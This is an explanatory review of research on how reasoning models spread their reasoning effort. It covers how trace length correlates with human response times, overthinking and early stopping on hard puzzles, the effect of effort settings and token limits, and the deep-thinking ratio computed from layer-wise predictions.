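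In the real data, the correlation between reasoning length and human response time averaged 0.57 within tasks and was 0.97 across tasks. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that the two quantities have in common, so 0.57 corresponds to about a third. The correlation was lower than average for some tasks. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, cites 0.43 for syllogisms and 0.27 for relational reasoning, and adds that de Varda and colleagues replicated their findings with five other reasoning models.

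The correlation of 0.97 is the more striking of the two, but it rests on seven points, one for each task. A conventional 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to nearly 1. Even 0.8 would be a strong correlation, but the interval assumes that the tasks are a random sample of reasoning tasks, and the researchers chose them. Arithmetic took people the least time and models the shortest reasoning, while the grid puzzles took the most time and the longest reasoning. Tasks this far apart can produce a high correlation even if those in between are partly out of order. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) left out the grid puzzles, used two other models, and found a correlation of 0.89 across the remaining six tasks.

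Problem length may also contribute. People need more time to read a longer text, and a model may write more if it restates the text before reasoning about it. Hu and Wang's models wrote more for the "intuitive" judgments about short stories than for any of the other five tasks, which is odd if trace length reflects only the difficulty of the thinking. In Arthur's experiment, problem length correlated with people's response times at 0.67, so Arthur removed the effect of length before comparing people with models.

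### Three letters and three replies

In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) object that de Varda and colleagues never changed the length of a reasoning trace. Vankov and colleagues did so with gpt-oss-120b, from no trace to the high effort setting, and accuracy barely changed in five of six tasks. They also compared 12 additions with one-digit and two-digit numbers. People took longer over the two-digit ones, but the model wrote about the same number of tokens for both.

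Vankov and colleagues suggest that the correlation comes from training. If the training data pair harder problems with longer worked solutions, a model can learn to write at length whenever a problem resembles the hard ones, whether or not it needs the extra text.

According to Hu and Wang, de Varda and colleagues replied that the length of a trace is linked to accuracy and follows known sources of difficulty in arithmetic. A model may write a surprising amount about 2 + 2, but de Varda and colleagues regard this as a minimum length, above which traces grow with the complexity of the sum.

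The accuracy result is weaker evidence against the correlation than it appears, because these tasks are easy for current models. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, averaged 95.9% on the six tasks when Hu and colleagues asked it to think step by step, so extra reasoning can't add much. Adults also take longer over 8 + 5 than over 2 + 2, even though extra time doesn't make them more accurate at 8 + 5. Vankov and colleagues do show that gpt-oss-120b could have solved most of the problems without the tokens it wrote. A token count therefore measures how much computation the model used, which may be far more than the problem required.

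In the second letter, Yueqing Hu, who also led the study with the six tasks, argued that the text of a trace may help a model reach its answer without describing the computation that produced the answer. De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace's length can be informative even if its text does not describe the computation accurately. People's spoken accounts of how they solved a problem are not fully reliable either.

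This reply seems right about the token count. Each token takes another pass through the network, so even a nonsensical trace involves computation. De Varda had told MIT News that traces often contain errors and nonsensical passages even when the final answer is correct, and that the real computation probably does not take place in language. Whether the words describe the reasoning is a separate question that needs experiments on the content of traces. However, the reply does not address the fact that a count gives the same weight to a token that repeats the question as to one that carries an intermediate result.

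In the remaining letter, Marin Dujmović argued that people and models can behave in similar ways without sharing a mechanism. A bird and a car, for example, both take longer to cover a longer distance, but this doesn't show that they move in the same way. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were not claiming a shared mechanism, and that the similarity between models' reasoning lengths and human response times is a real phenomenon that deserves an explanation.

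### A claim about the problem being solved

According to Hu and Wang, the replies defend the correlation at the "rational" level, not the "algorithmic" level. A description at the algorithmic level gives the steps a system takes, while one at the rational level gives the problem it has to solve and what a sensible use of limited resources would look like. One person may work out 81 times 17 as 80 times 17 plus another 17, and a second as 81 times 10 plus 81 times 7. Their algorithms differ, but both will need longer for 8,134 times 1,729. If they worked through a hundred multiplications, their times would correlate, because each problem requires a similar amount of work by any reasonable method.

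The claim is narrower than some of the earlier ones. In November 2025 the researchers concluded, in MIT News' words, that reasoning models have "a human-like approach to thinking" in at least one important way, though they said even then that they did not know whether models and brains represent information similarly. Vankov and colleagues point out that the PNAS article also presented the results as a challenge to the view that human-like thinking requires a symbolic architecture, one that applies explicit rules to symbols. But researchers disagree about whether reasoning models themselves carry out symbolic processes, so the correlation could not settle whether that view is correct. The narrower claim is even less able to settle this because it leaves the algorithm open.

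The narrower claim is still informative, because it could have been false. A program that looked up every answer in a table would take about as long on a hard problem as on an easy one. A reasoning model might also have written the most on problems that people find trivial. This mostly did not happen. That result is a fact about the models, but the structure of the problems may explain much of it.

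### Changing the effort setting

Hu and Wang tested whether the match with human times depends on how much reasoning the user asks for. They ran gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the six tasks at the low, medium and high effort settings, and correlated the logarithm of the token count with the logarithm of people's response times. Within tasks, the correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.87 for the smaller model and from 0.27 to 0.91 for the larger one. At every setting, the correlation averaged about 0.51 within tasks and was 0.89 across tasks.

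Hu and Wang conclude that training determines how a model distributes its reasoning across problems, and that the effort setting only limits the total amount of reasoning. They compare the model to a skilled person who reasons in much the same way when given more time.

The experiment tests this conclusion only weakly, because the setting had little effect on trace length. On both arithmetic tasks, the traces were about as long at the high setting as at the low one. Their length changed more on the logic and relational tasks, but still little compared with the differences between tasks. If two settings produce nearly the same traces, they must also produce nearly the same correlations. Hu and Wang acknowledge that a stable correlation would be uninformative if the setting failed to change the length.

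Hu and Wang used Bayes factors to test whether the effort setting affects the correlation. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, here that the setting has an effect and that it has none. The three comparisons between settings gave factors of 0.41, 0.42 and 0.43. At 0.41, the data are about 2.4 times as probable if the setting has no effect. By the convention Hu and Wang follow, any factor between one third and three is inconclusive. Each comparison used only 12 pairs of correlations, from two models and six tasks.

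Doubling every token count also leaves the correlation unchanged, because it adds the same amount to every logarithm. A setting that greatly lengthened all traces in proportion would therefore appear to have no effect on the match with people. A better test would use problems on which the setting makes a large difference, such as the competition mathematics on which gpt-oss-120b did far better at high effort than at low, and check whether the extra tokens went to the problems that people find hardest.

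Hu and Wang's analysis of arithmetic is more informative. They compared easier and harder sums in four ways:

- addition with subtraction
- sums without a carry with sums that need one
- two numbers with three
- one-digit numbers with two-digit numbers

The 48 comparisons covered each contrast in digits and in words, for two models at three effort settings. In 47 of them, the model wrote more tokens for the version that people find harder. The exception was a negligible difference between one-digit and two-digit sums written in words, for the smaller model at high effort.

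The count of 47 out of 48 comparisons somewhat overstates the evidence. The effort setting hardly changed the arithmetic traces, so the comparisons at medium and high effort nearly repeat those at low effort, and there are closer to 16 separate results than 48. Some contrasts also make the problem itself longer. For example, a sum with three numbers takes more tokens to copy out than a sum with two, even before any calculation.

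Carrying is a better test because sums with and without a carry can be equally long, as with 17 + 25 and 12 + 25. People were reliably slower on sums with a carry when the numbers were written in digits, but not when they were written in words. With digits, gpt-oss-120b wrote reliably more tokens for sums with a carry at all three settings, while the smaller model did not. The larger model's result is hard to explain if it writes more only when a problem looks longer. But it could have learned from its training data that sums with a carry have longer solutions, since they need an extra step.

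The digit contrast seems to contradict Vankov and colleagues, who found no such difference in gpt-oss-120b. Both results may be correct. Hu and Wang recorded only which version used more tokens, so a difference of a few tokens was enough to count. Vankov and colleagues expected two-digit sums to use many more tokens, and they looked at only 12 problems.

### Models trained to copy traces

If models learn the length of their traces from worked examples, as Vankov and colleagues suspect, then training a model on examples of suitable length should be enough to produce the match with human times. Hu and colleagues tested something close to this. They studied distillation, in which developers train a smaller "student" model to reproduce the output of a stronger "teacher". DeepSeek had made six such students by training existing models on traces from R1. Hu and colleagues compared them with R1,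 with DeepSeek-V3 and with the six original models, on the same six tasks:

| Models | Average correlation with human times | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 0.64 | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.56 | 95.9% |
| Six original models | 0.53 | 85.7% |
| The same six after distillation | 0.34 | 90.0% |

After distillation, the students were more accurate, but the lengths of their reasoning traces matched human response times less well than before, and much less well than R1's did.

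The student models learned from R1's traces, which follow human difficulty fairly well, yet they did not pick up the pattern. This counts against the simplest version of Vankov and colleagues' explanation. However, the students may have imitated R1 poorly. Most were far smaller than R1, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. The difference between teacher and students was also only just statistically significant.

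Hu and colleagues conclude that the match between reasoning length and human response times emerges from reinforcement learning, R1's training by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. Training by imitation, by contrast, gives a filler word as much weight as a decisive step. Their own figures for the other models make this conclusion doubtful. Without R1's training, the original six models reached a correlation of 0.53 and V3 reached 0.56 when the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the question. Reinforcement learning may have raised the correlation a little, but most of it was already there. Working through a problem in writing may be enough to produce the match, since a problem with more steps takes more words.

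Hu and colleagues also propose a "linear inflation law" to explain the drop in correlation. They divided each model's average number of tokens by its accuracy, and the students' figures were about 2.44 times those of the original models. From this they infer that a student lengthens its old output by a fixed factor regardless of the problem. But multiplying the length of every trace by the same factor would leave the correlation unchanged, so the law does not explain the drop. For the correlation to fall from 0.53 to 0.34, the students must have lengthened some traces more than others, in a pattern unrelated to what people find hard.

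### Ambiguous stories and invented words

The form of an arithmetic or logic problem often reveals how hard it is. A model could learn that certain kinds of syllogism come with long solutions and write more about them without searching any harder. Arthur therefore turned to abductive reasoning, which means choosing the best explanation for incomplete evidence. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and the performers later have to pretend that something was part of the act. The two possible explanations are that Alec jumped up in front of everyone and that his phone rang during a performance. The phone is the better explanation, but the form of the sentences doesn't show this or how difficult the choice is.

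Arthur gave 160 such items to seven reasoning models and to 120 people, who answered 40 each. After Arthur controlled for text length, the correlations between token counts and human response times ranged from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for gpt-oss-120b. Model size did not predict the correlation, as gpt-oss-20b came second at 0.41, ahead of the much larger R1 at 0.33. DeepSeek-V3 was lower still at 0.20, but its difference from R1 was not statistically significant, which is a second reason to doubt that the match depends on reinforcement learning.

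People and models also tended to fail on the same items. People chose correctly 82.5% of the time on the items R1 got right and 47.8% of the time on those it got wrong, which is slightly worse than guessing. Arthur takes the shared errors as a sign that the models had not memorised the answers, though the items are public and the models may have seen them in training.

Arthur's experiment also suggests that studies with a single trace per problem underestimate the correlation between trace length and human response times. Trace length varies by chance, as one person's response time does, which is why researchers average response times over many people. When Arthur ran gpt-oss-20b 25 times on each item, with the randomness its developers recommend, and averaged the token counts, the correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55. For R1 it rose only from 0.33 to 0.37, which could be due to chance. De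 Varda and colleagues' average of 0.57 within tasks might therefore be too low, at least for some models.

Reasoning length matches human response times much less closely for invented words. *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) used two Italian experiments with pseudowords, which look like words of a language but have no meaning. In the first experiment, people saw a real word, such as *alcolismo* (alcoholism), and chose which of two pseudowords, such as *enfi* and *mavinchi*, seemed closer to it in meaning. In the second, they saw a pseudoword and chose between two real words. Each experiment had 50 items and 60 participants. Chen and colleagues gave the same items to R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, with and without an instruction to answer as a native Italian speaker would.

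Testing two models with two instructions in two experiments gave eight correlations between reasoning tokens and human response times. The only statistically significant one was 0.28 (p = 0.046), for o4-mini in the first experiment without the native-speaker instruction. If there were no real relation, eight independent tests would produce at least one such result about a third of the time, so this one is not reliable. R1's four correlations were −0.10, 0.21, 0.02 and −0.05.

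Chen and colleagues also compared token counts with how evenly people split between the two options, as another measure of difficulty. In the second experiment, o4-mini used more tokens on items where people were more evenly split, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.29. R1 showed no such relation. The two o4-mini correlations would also not be significant after a standard correction for eight tests.

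A test with 50 items would almost always detect a true correlation of 0.57, the average in de Varda and colleagues' study, but would miss one of 0.3 nearly half the time. The 50-item study therefore makes a correlation as strong as the one for arithmetic and logic very unlikely here, but a weak one is still possible.

The models' answers suggest why the match disappeared. Chen and colleagues asked each question three times, and o4-mini gave the same answer every time on only 16% to 32% of the items, compared with the 25% expected from coin tosses. In the first experiment, neither reasoning model agreed with people's choices reliably more often than chance. People seem to judge these words partly by fragments that recall real words, and the models may not receive the same fragments. For example, GPT-4o's vocabulary splits the pseudoword *mesetta* into *mes* and *etta*, an Italian diminutive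 ending, but splits *silargloipe* into *sil*, *arg*, *lo* and *ipe*. Chen and colleagues offer this as a speculative explanation, along with the small share of Italian in most training data. If either explanation is right, the models largely lacked the information that made an item hard for people, so the length of their traces could not have reflected that difficulty.

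## How models spread reasoning over easy and hard problems

Reasoning models tend to write the most on problems that take people longest, but the extra text may not help. A model could write ten thousand tokens on a problem it has no chance of solving, or keep writing after it has found the answer. To judge how well a model spreads its reasoning, researchers need a standard for how much reasoning each problem should get.

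### The value of further thought

A common standard is that further thought is worthwhile as long as the expected improvement in the answer exceeds the cost of thinking. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this approach in 1991. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, gives a version for a single further step:

value of computation = E[V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t) | s_t] − κ

Here s_t is the thinker's state after t steps, and V(s_t) is the expected value of stopping there and giving the best available answer. E[… | s_t] is the expected change in that value from one more step, given the current state, and κ is the penalty for taking that step. The thinker should continue while the result is above zero.

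Suppose each question in an exam is worth 10 points, and a student who spends a minute on one question gives up 0.6 points she could have earned on others. If she has a 50% chance of being right, she can expect 5 points if she stops now. If another minute would raise her chance to 65%, she could expect 6.5 points, so she would gain 1.5 points on this question and give up 0.6 on the others.

| Question | Chance now | Chance after another minute | Gain in points | Gain minus cost |
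|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 97% | 99% | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Medium | 50% | 65% | 1.5 | +0.9 |
| Medium, a minute later | 65% | 70% | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Very hard | 5% | 7% | 0.2 | −0.4 |

She should spend one more minute on the medium question and none on the others. Under this rule, effort first rises with difficulty and then falls, because more work is unlikely to help once a problem is hard enough.

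The one-step version of the rule can stop too early. A proof may need ten minutes of preparation before the chance of success changes, so a sensible student also considers what several steps would achieve together. The rule also depends on what the thinker values. If training rewarded a model for long answers whether or not they were correct, more text would still be valuable by that standard even when it no longer improved the answer.

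### Registering difficulty and allocating work

Wang distinguishes between registering difficulty (spending longer on harder problems) and allocating work (distributing further effort after running into difficulty). Two students may both spend longer on hard questions, but one soon drops the questions she can't do while the other fills pages with failed attempts. A correlation between response times and token counts across problems would not distinguish these two patterns.

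To study allocation, Wang reanalysed the data that de Varda and colleagues had released, using three tasks and six reasoning models. Hard problems both take longer and produce more failures, so Wang compared successful and failed attempts at the same problem. Converted from logarithms, the estimates for typical length are:

| Task | People's successful attempts, compared with failed ones | Models' successful traces, compared with failed ones |
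|---|---|---|
| Coloured-grid puzzles | 27% longer | 21% shorter |
| Judgments about short stories | 11% longer (not statistically significant) | 28% shorter |
| Relational reasoning | 52% longer | 36% longer |

On the grid puzzles, people who failed had often stopped early, whereas models that failed had usually written more. Records of people's changes to the grid partly support the explanation that they stopped early. Among failed human attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 changes and the slowest quarter 79, so some people gave up quickly and others worked hard without success. Accounting for the number of changes roughly halved the difference in time between successful and failed attempts.

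Models resembled people more in relational reasoning, where successful attempts were longer than failed ones for both. This result is fragile because each model made only five to eight errors. When Wang analysed people and models together on the 58 problems they shared, the models' failed traces were again longer than their successful ones.

Neither the human data nor the model data follow one solver through repeated attempts. The human data do not identify participants, so the pattern could arise because conscientious people both take longer and succeed more often. Each model attempted each problem once, so the failed and successful traces for a puzzle come from different models. However, some evidence from repeated answers points the same way. The Decoder's *Study shows why reasoning models often think far beyond the solution* reports that in 72% of cases with both correct and incorrect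 answers, the longer answer was more often wrong.

Failed traces on the grid puzzles also contained more words such as "wait" and "actually" than successful traces of the same length, and in relational reasoning, failed traces repeated more phrases. Reasoning training is probably not the only cause of long failures, since DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, also wrote more when it got relational problems wrong.

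Long reasoning that ends in a wrong answer is not necessarily wasteful. If extra reasoning raises the chance of success, a model that keeps reasoning will solve more problems and also produce some long failures. Wang therefore proposes giving models randomly chosen token limits and measuring how accuracy changes.

Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, similarly cut off the reasoning traces of Qwen3-14B, a small open model, at fixed lengths and took the answer it favoured at that point. On 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question, accuracy was 50.4% without reasoning, 60.0% with up to 512 tokens, 70.8% with up to 2,048, 76.6% with up to 8,192 and 76.8% with no cut-off. Some questions therefore benefited from several thousand tokens of reasoning, but going beyond 8,192 barely raised accuracy.

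### Overlong and misplaced reasoning

Models sometimes write more reasoning for a single step than for a whole problem that includes it. In *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek's R1 to square a number, and separately to work out a sum and then square the result. R1 wrote 1,197 reasoning tokens for the squaring question and 817 for the question with both steps. It was also less accurate on the squaring question, at 38% compared with 50%. The main experiments used eight runs per question. If this test did too, the accuracy figures correspond to three and four correct answers, a difference of one.

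In those experiments, such reversals were uncommon. Zhang and colleagues wrote 40 series of questions in which the solver repeats the same operation between one and 30 times. For ten of 11 models, the rank correlation between the number of repetitions and the average number of tokens was at least 0.967. The exception, a very small model with 1.5 billion parameters, had a correlation of 0.875 overall and tended to write less as the language questions got longer.

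The models did worse on a stricter test. If two questions are unrelated, answering them together should take about as many tokens in total as answering them separately. Zhang and colleagues paired 500 mathematics questions from different subjects, and the token count for both questions together differed from the sum of the separate counts by between 32% and 53% on average, depending on the model. Chance variation between runs accounts for some of this difference.

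Better allocation may also improve accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained four small models on correct solutions whose lengths nearly added up in this way. For an eight-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 54.5% to 59.5%, compared with 57.5% after training on randomly chosen correct solutions. They argue that reasoning should ideally grow in proportion to the number of steps in the shortest solution. This suits problems that a model can solve, but a model that followed it would also write the most on problems it can't solve, where the value of computation may be close to zero.

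Models also often reason for too long on single questions. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash found the same answer to a competition problem about a lottery by a similar method, but GPT-5.2 used about 500 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used more than 11,000. The Decoder compares answers from a single model, QwQ-32B, and reports that the shortest were two percentage points more accurate and used 31% fewer tokens.

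These comparisons do not establish that long reasoning causes errors. A model may write more because its attempt is already going badly. Experiments that change the amount of reasoning are more informative. According to daily.dev's *Anthropic researchers discover the weird AI problem*, models often did worse on simple counting tasks and deduction puzzles when researchers gave them more time to think. Irrelevant information distracted the Claude models, while OpenAI's models relied too much on how the problem was framed. Carlon and colleagues found the opposite on average for Qwen3-14B, so the effect of extra reasoning depends on the task.

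A model can also write a long trace without working enough on any one idea. An article in The Decoder describes a study in which models similar to o1 used 225% more tokens on wrong answers than on right ones and changed approach 418% more often. The researchers concluded that the models often abandoned approaches too early. This problem can't be detected from total length alone, because a trace with ten abandoned approaches can be as long as one that follows a single approach to the end.

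### The Illusion of Thinking

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported that reasoning models write less once puzzles become too hard for them. They used four kinds of puzzle whose size they could vary. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks has 2^n − 1 moves, so three disks need 7 moves and ten need 1,023. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own is present. The other two puzzles involved swapping checkers and restacking blocks.

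On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models often found the solution early and then explored wrong ones. They did better than ordinary models on medium-sized puzzles, but every model failed on the largest. Reasoning traces grew with puzzle size until accuracy approached zero, then became shorter, although the models were mostly far below their token limits. The traces shortened most in o3-mini and less in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

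Shojaee and colleagues call this drop counterintuitive and see it as a basic limit on the models' reasoning. But the value of computation also falls when success becomes unlikely, so effort should drop at this point. People seem to reduce their effort in the same way, as their pupils narrow when a string of digits is too long to memorise.

This explanation requires that the models have information about their chances of solving a problem, and that this information influences when they stop. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) provides some evidence for the first condition, since probes could predict a problem's difficulty from the activations of several models. It also reports that on very hard problems some models wrote less while others kept writing more. Neither result shows that information about difficulty shortens the traces.

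It is also unclear whether stopping early was sensible in the Tower of Hanoi, because a simple method solves the puzzle for any number of disks. When Shojaee and colleagues put this method in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same number of disks.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) argues that the problem was the length of the answer. The models had to list every move, at about ten tokens per move. A list for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and one for 13 disks about 82,000, which is over the 64,000-token limit for most of the models. Mistakes also become more likely as the list gets longer. A model that gets each token right 99.99% of the time and can't correct itself has only a 37% chance of writing 10,000 tokens without a mistake.

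Lawsen concedes that most models failed before nine disks, well short of the limit, since an eight-disk list of moves needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen suggests that the models misjudged how much they could write, and quotes one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen instead asked for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, several models almost always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, although there were few trials. The models could evidently state the general method, which is easier than carrying out 32,767 moves without a mistake.

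Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether answer length was the cause by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still ran into trouble at about eight disks, so answer length cannot be the whole explanation. It also used fewer tokens per request once the puzzles became too hard. When two copies of the model took turns, though, they kept using many tokens and often moved the disks back and forth without finishing. The drop in reasoning therefore depends partly on how researchers present the task.

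Lawsen's other objection is that Shojaee and colleagues counted failures on impossible River Crossing puzzles against the models. Under the rules, a boat that holds three people cannot get six or more pairs across. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four. It used the most tokens and failed most often with four or five pairs and a boat that held three. However, impossible puzzles don't explain every failure in the Apple study, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

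Failing the Tower of Hanoi puzzle at eight disks does not distinguish models from people either. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, largely agrees with Shojaee and colleagues but acknowledges that many people make mistakes at that size.

AI systems have since handled much longer tasks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system built on language models that made no mistakes in more than a million steps, about as many as it takes to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks.

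Newer models can also reason more as solvable problems get larger. In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 three tasks with inputs of increasing size, such as deciding whether a string of digits contains more ones than zeros. The number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to the size of the input. They also proved that these tasks require a number of tokens that grows at least in proportion to the input if a model can take in only a fixed amount of information at each step. When they set token limits that were too low, accuracy fell sharply. If a model reasoned more as solvable problems got larger and less when problems were unsolvable, its behavior would fit the value of computation, but no study here tested both on the same problems with a current model.

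### What effort settings change

An effort setting is only guidance, and in the gpt-oss models no setting specifies a target length. The same label can also produce very different token counts in different models. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) found that average token counts never fell as the setting increased, but the highest average was 1,076 tokens per question for Claude Opus 4.6 and 7,611 for GPT-5.2.

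Carlon and colleagues tested whether a lower effort setting makes each token more useful or just makes the model stop sooner. They let gpt-oss finish a question at low or medium effort, then cut off a high-effort trace for the same question at the same length. Answers from the completed lower-effort reasoning were 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate than those from the cut-off traces, across two models and two sets of questions.

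Most of this advantage probably comes from stopping sooner. With a fixed cut-off of 512 tokens, the lower settings gained mainly on questions where they had finished and the high setting had not. When both were still reasoning, the differences were small and inconsistent. A user with a strict deadline may therefore do better with low effort, although high effort could be more accurate if the model was allowed to finish.

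Telling a model how many tokens it may use has a much weaker effect. When Carlon and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B a limit and asked it to be concise, its traces became 12% to 17% shorter, but the size of the limit made little difference. On difficult science questions, the median trace had 3,740 tokens with a stated limit of 512 and 3,925 with a limit of 16,384. Although the model did not use the limit to plan the length of its reasoning, a probe could identify the limit from the activations at the end of the prompt with about 94% accuracy. The probe's accuracy mostly fell to chance once reasoning began.

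### Variation between runs

The same model can use very different amounts of reasoning when it answers the same question again. Chen and colleagues ran 60 competition problems six times each on three models, without changing the prompt:

| Model | Typical variation, as a share of the average | Largest ratio of longest to shortest run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 38% | 9.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24% | 2.9 |
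| Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | 2.0 |

The middle column gives the standard deviation of a problem's token count across runs, divided by the mean. On average across the three models, a problem's longest run was 2.6 times as long as its shortest. A token count accurately records how much a model wrote in one run, but it is a poor measure of how much reasoning the problem usually receives.

Averaging several runs reduces the uncertainty in proportion to the square root of the number of runs. For a model that varies as much as GPT-5 Mini, the uncertainty is 38% for one run, about 13% for an average of eight, and about 8% for an average of 25. Zhang and colleagues found that R1 wrote 380 more tokens to square a number than to sum and then square. If R1 varied as much as GPT-5 Mini and they ran each question eight times, the difference would have a standard error of about 195 tokens and fall just short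 of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

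## How late in the network a prediction settles

A token count gives every token the same weight. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) instead count the tokens whose predictions keep changing until the last few layers, and call the share of such tokens the deep-thinking ratio. The paper's plain-language summary compares the network to a building where predictions for easy words settle on the ground floor and those for difficult words keep changing all the way to the top.

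### Reading a prediction from each layer

After its last layer, a model obtains its scores for the next token by multiplying the activations by an output matrix. The activations after earlier layers are lists of the same length, so a researcher can multiply them by the same matrix and obtain a provisional prediction. This technique, called the logit lens, comes from a 2020 blog post by a writer known as nostalgebraist. For token t and layer l:

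p(t,l) = softmax(W h(t,l))

Here h(t,l) stands for the activations, W is the output matrix, and softmax is the usual conversion from scores to probabilities. Chen and colleagues then compare each provisional prediction with the final one, p(t,L), where L is the number of layers. They use the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

D(t,l) = H((p(t,L) + p(t,l)) / 2) − ½ H(p(t,L)) − ½ H(p(t,l))

H is entropy, −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i), which is larger when the probability is spread over more tokens. The divergence is 0 when the two predictions are identical and 1 when they have no token in common.

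The settling depth c(t) is the first layer at which the divergence falls to a threshold g or below:

c(t) = min { l : D(t,l) ≤ g }

Chen and colleagues set g to 0.5, which is a lenient threshold. If only the tokens "12" and "13" are possible and the last layer gives "13" a probability of 90%, an earlier layer that gives "13" 10% has a divergence of 0.53 and has not settled. A layer that gives "13" 20% has a divergence of 0.40 and counts as settled, even though it gives "12" 80%.

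### Computing the ratio

A token counts as a deep-thinking token if its settling depth lies in the last part of the network, from layer ⌈ρL⌉ onwards. The brackets mean rounding up, and ρ is the depth fraction, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.85. In gpt-oss-120b, with 36 layers, this part consists of layers 31 to 36. For an output of T tokens:

deep-thinking ratio = (number of tokens with c(t) ≥ ⌈ρL⌉) / T

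In a model with ten layers, only layers 9 and 10 count. Here are invented divergences for four tokens:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Settling depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| So | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 2 |
| x | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 6 |
| = | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 3 |
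| 13 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 9 |

Only "13" settles in layer 9 or later, so the ratio is one in four, or 25%.

The equals sign has a settling depth of 3 even though its prediction then moves away and doesn't return until layer 9. Chen and colleagues try to "enforce a strict notion of settling" by replacing each divergence with the smallest one so far. This doesn't change the settling depth, because the smallest value so far first reaches the threshold at the same layer as the divergence. A strict definition would use the first layer from which the divergence stays below the threshold. The equals sign would then settle at layer 9, and the ratio would be 50%.

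The paper also misdescribes the effect of the depth fraction, ρ. By its own formula, lowering ρ from 0.95 to 0.8 in a 36-layer model widens the band of counted layers from the last two to the last eight, so the ratio can only rise or stay the same. The text instead states that lowering ρ restricts the count to a narrower band of deeper layers and so reduces the ratio. Anyone reproducing the results should follow the formula, which agrees with the published algorithm.

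### Correlation with accuracy

Chen and colleagues tested eight model variants: gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at three effort settings each, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters trained on R1's traces. The questions came from two years of the AIME, another mathematics competition called HMMT, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question 25 times. The researchers sorted the answers by deep-thinking ratio into five equal groups and correlated the ratio with accuracy across the groups. They did the same for token count and four measures of confidence. These are the averages over the 32 combinations of model and benchmark:

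| Measure | Average correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Deep-thinking ratio | 0.687 |
| Self-certainty | 0.605 |
| Negative entropy | 0.571 |
| Average log-probability | 0.527 |
| Negative perplexity | 0.219 |
| Token count | −0.594 |

Self-certainty, the best of the confidence measures, increases as a model's next-token probabilities get further from uniform. The deep-thinking ratio had a higher correlation than self-certainty in 20 of the 32 combinations, and a negative correlation in only two.

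Grouping answers makes such correlations higher than they would be across individual answers. Suppose the five groups had accuracies of 58%, 59%, 60%, 61% and 62%, with evenly spaced ratios. The correlation would be 1 across groups but about 0.03 across individual answers. A high correlation over five groups shows that accuracy rises fairly steadily with the ratio, but the ratio may still be poor at separating right answers from wrong ones.

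With only five points, the correlation also depends heavily on how far apart the groups are. Negative perplexity is a rescaling of average log-probability that keeps the answers in the same order, so the two measures should produce the same five groups with the same accuracies. But for gpt-oss-20b at medium effort on AIME 2025, the correlation is 0.616 for log-probability and −0.677 for negative perplexity.

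Token count also predicts accuracy better than the table suggests. Longer answers were usually less accurate, so a rule that prefers shorter answers has an average correlation of 0.594. The rule failed in three combinations, all with gpt-oss-120b at low effort. Across the other seven model variants, the average correlation was 0.75 for shortness and 0.68 for the deep-thinking ratio. Excluding this variant after seeing the results favours shortness, but the comparison shows that the deep-thinking ratio's advantage depends largely on one model at one setting.

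The description also leaves unclear whether the researchers formed the groups within each question or across a whole benchmark. If they pooled the questions, part of the correlation could arise because easy questions produce both higher ratios and more correct answers.
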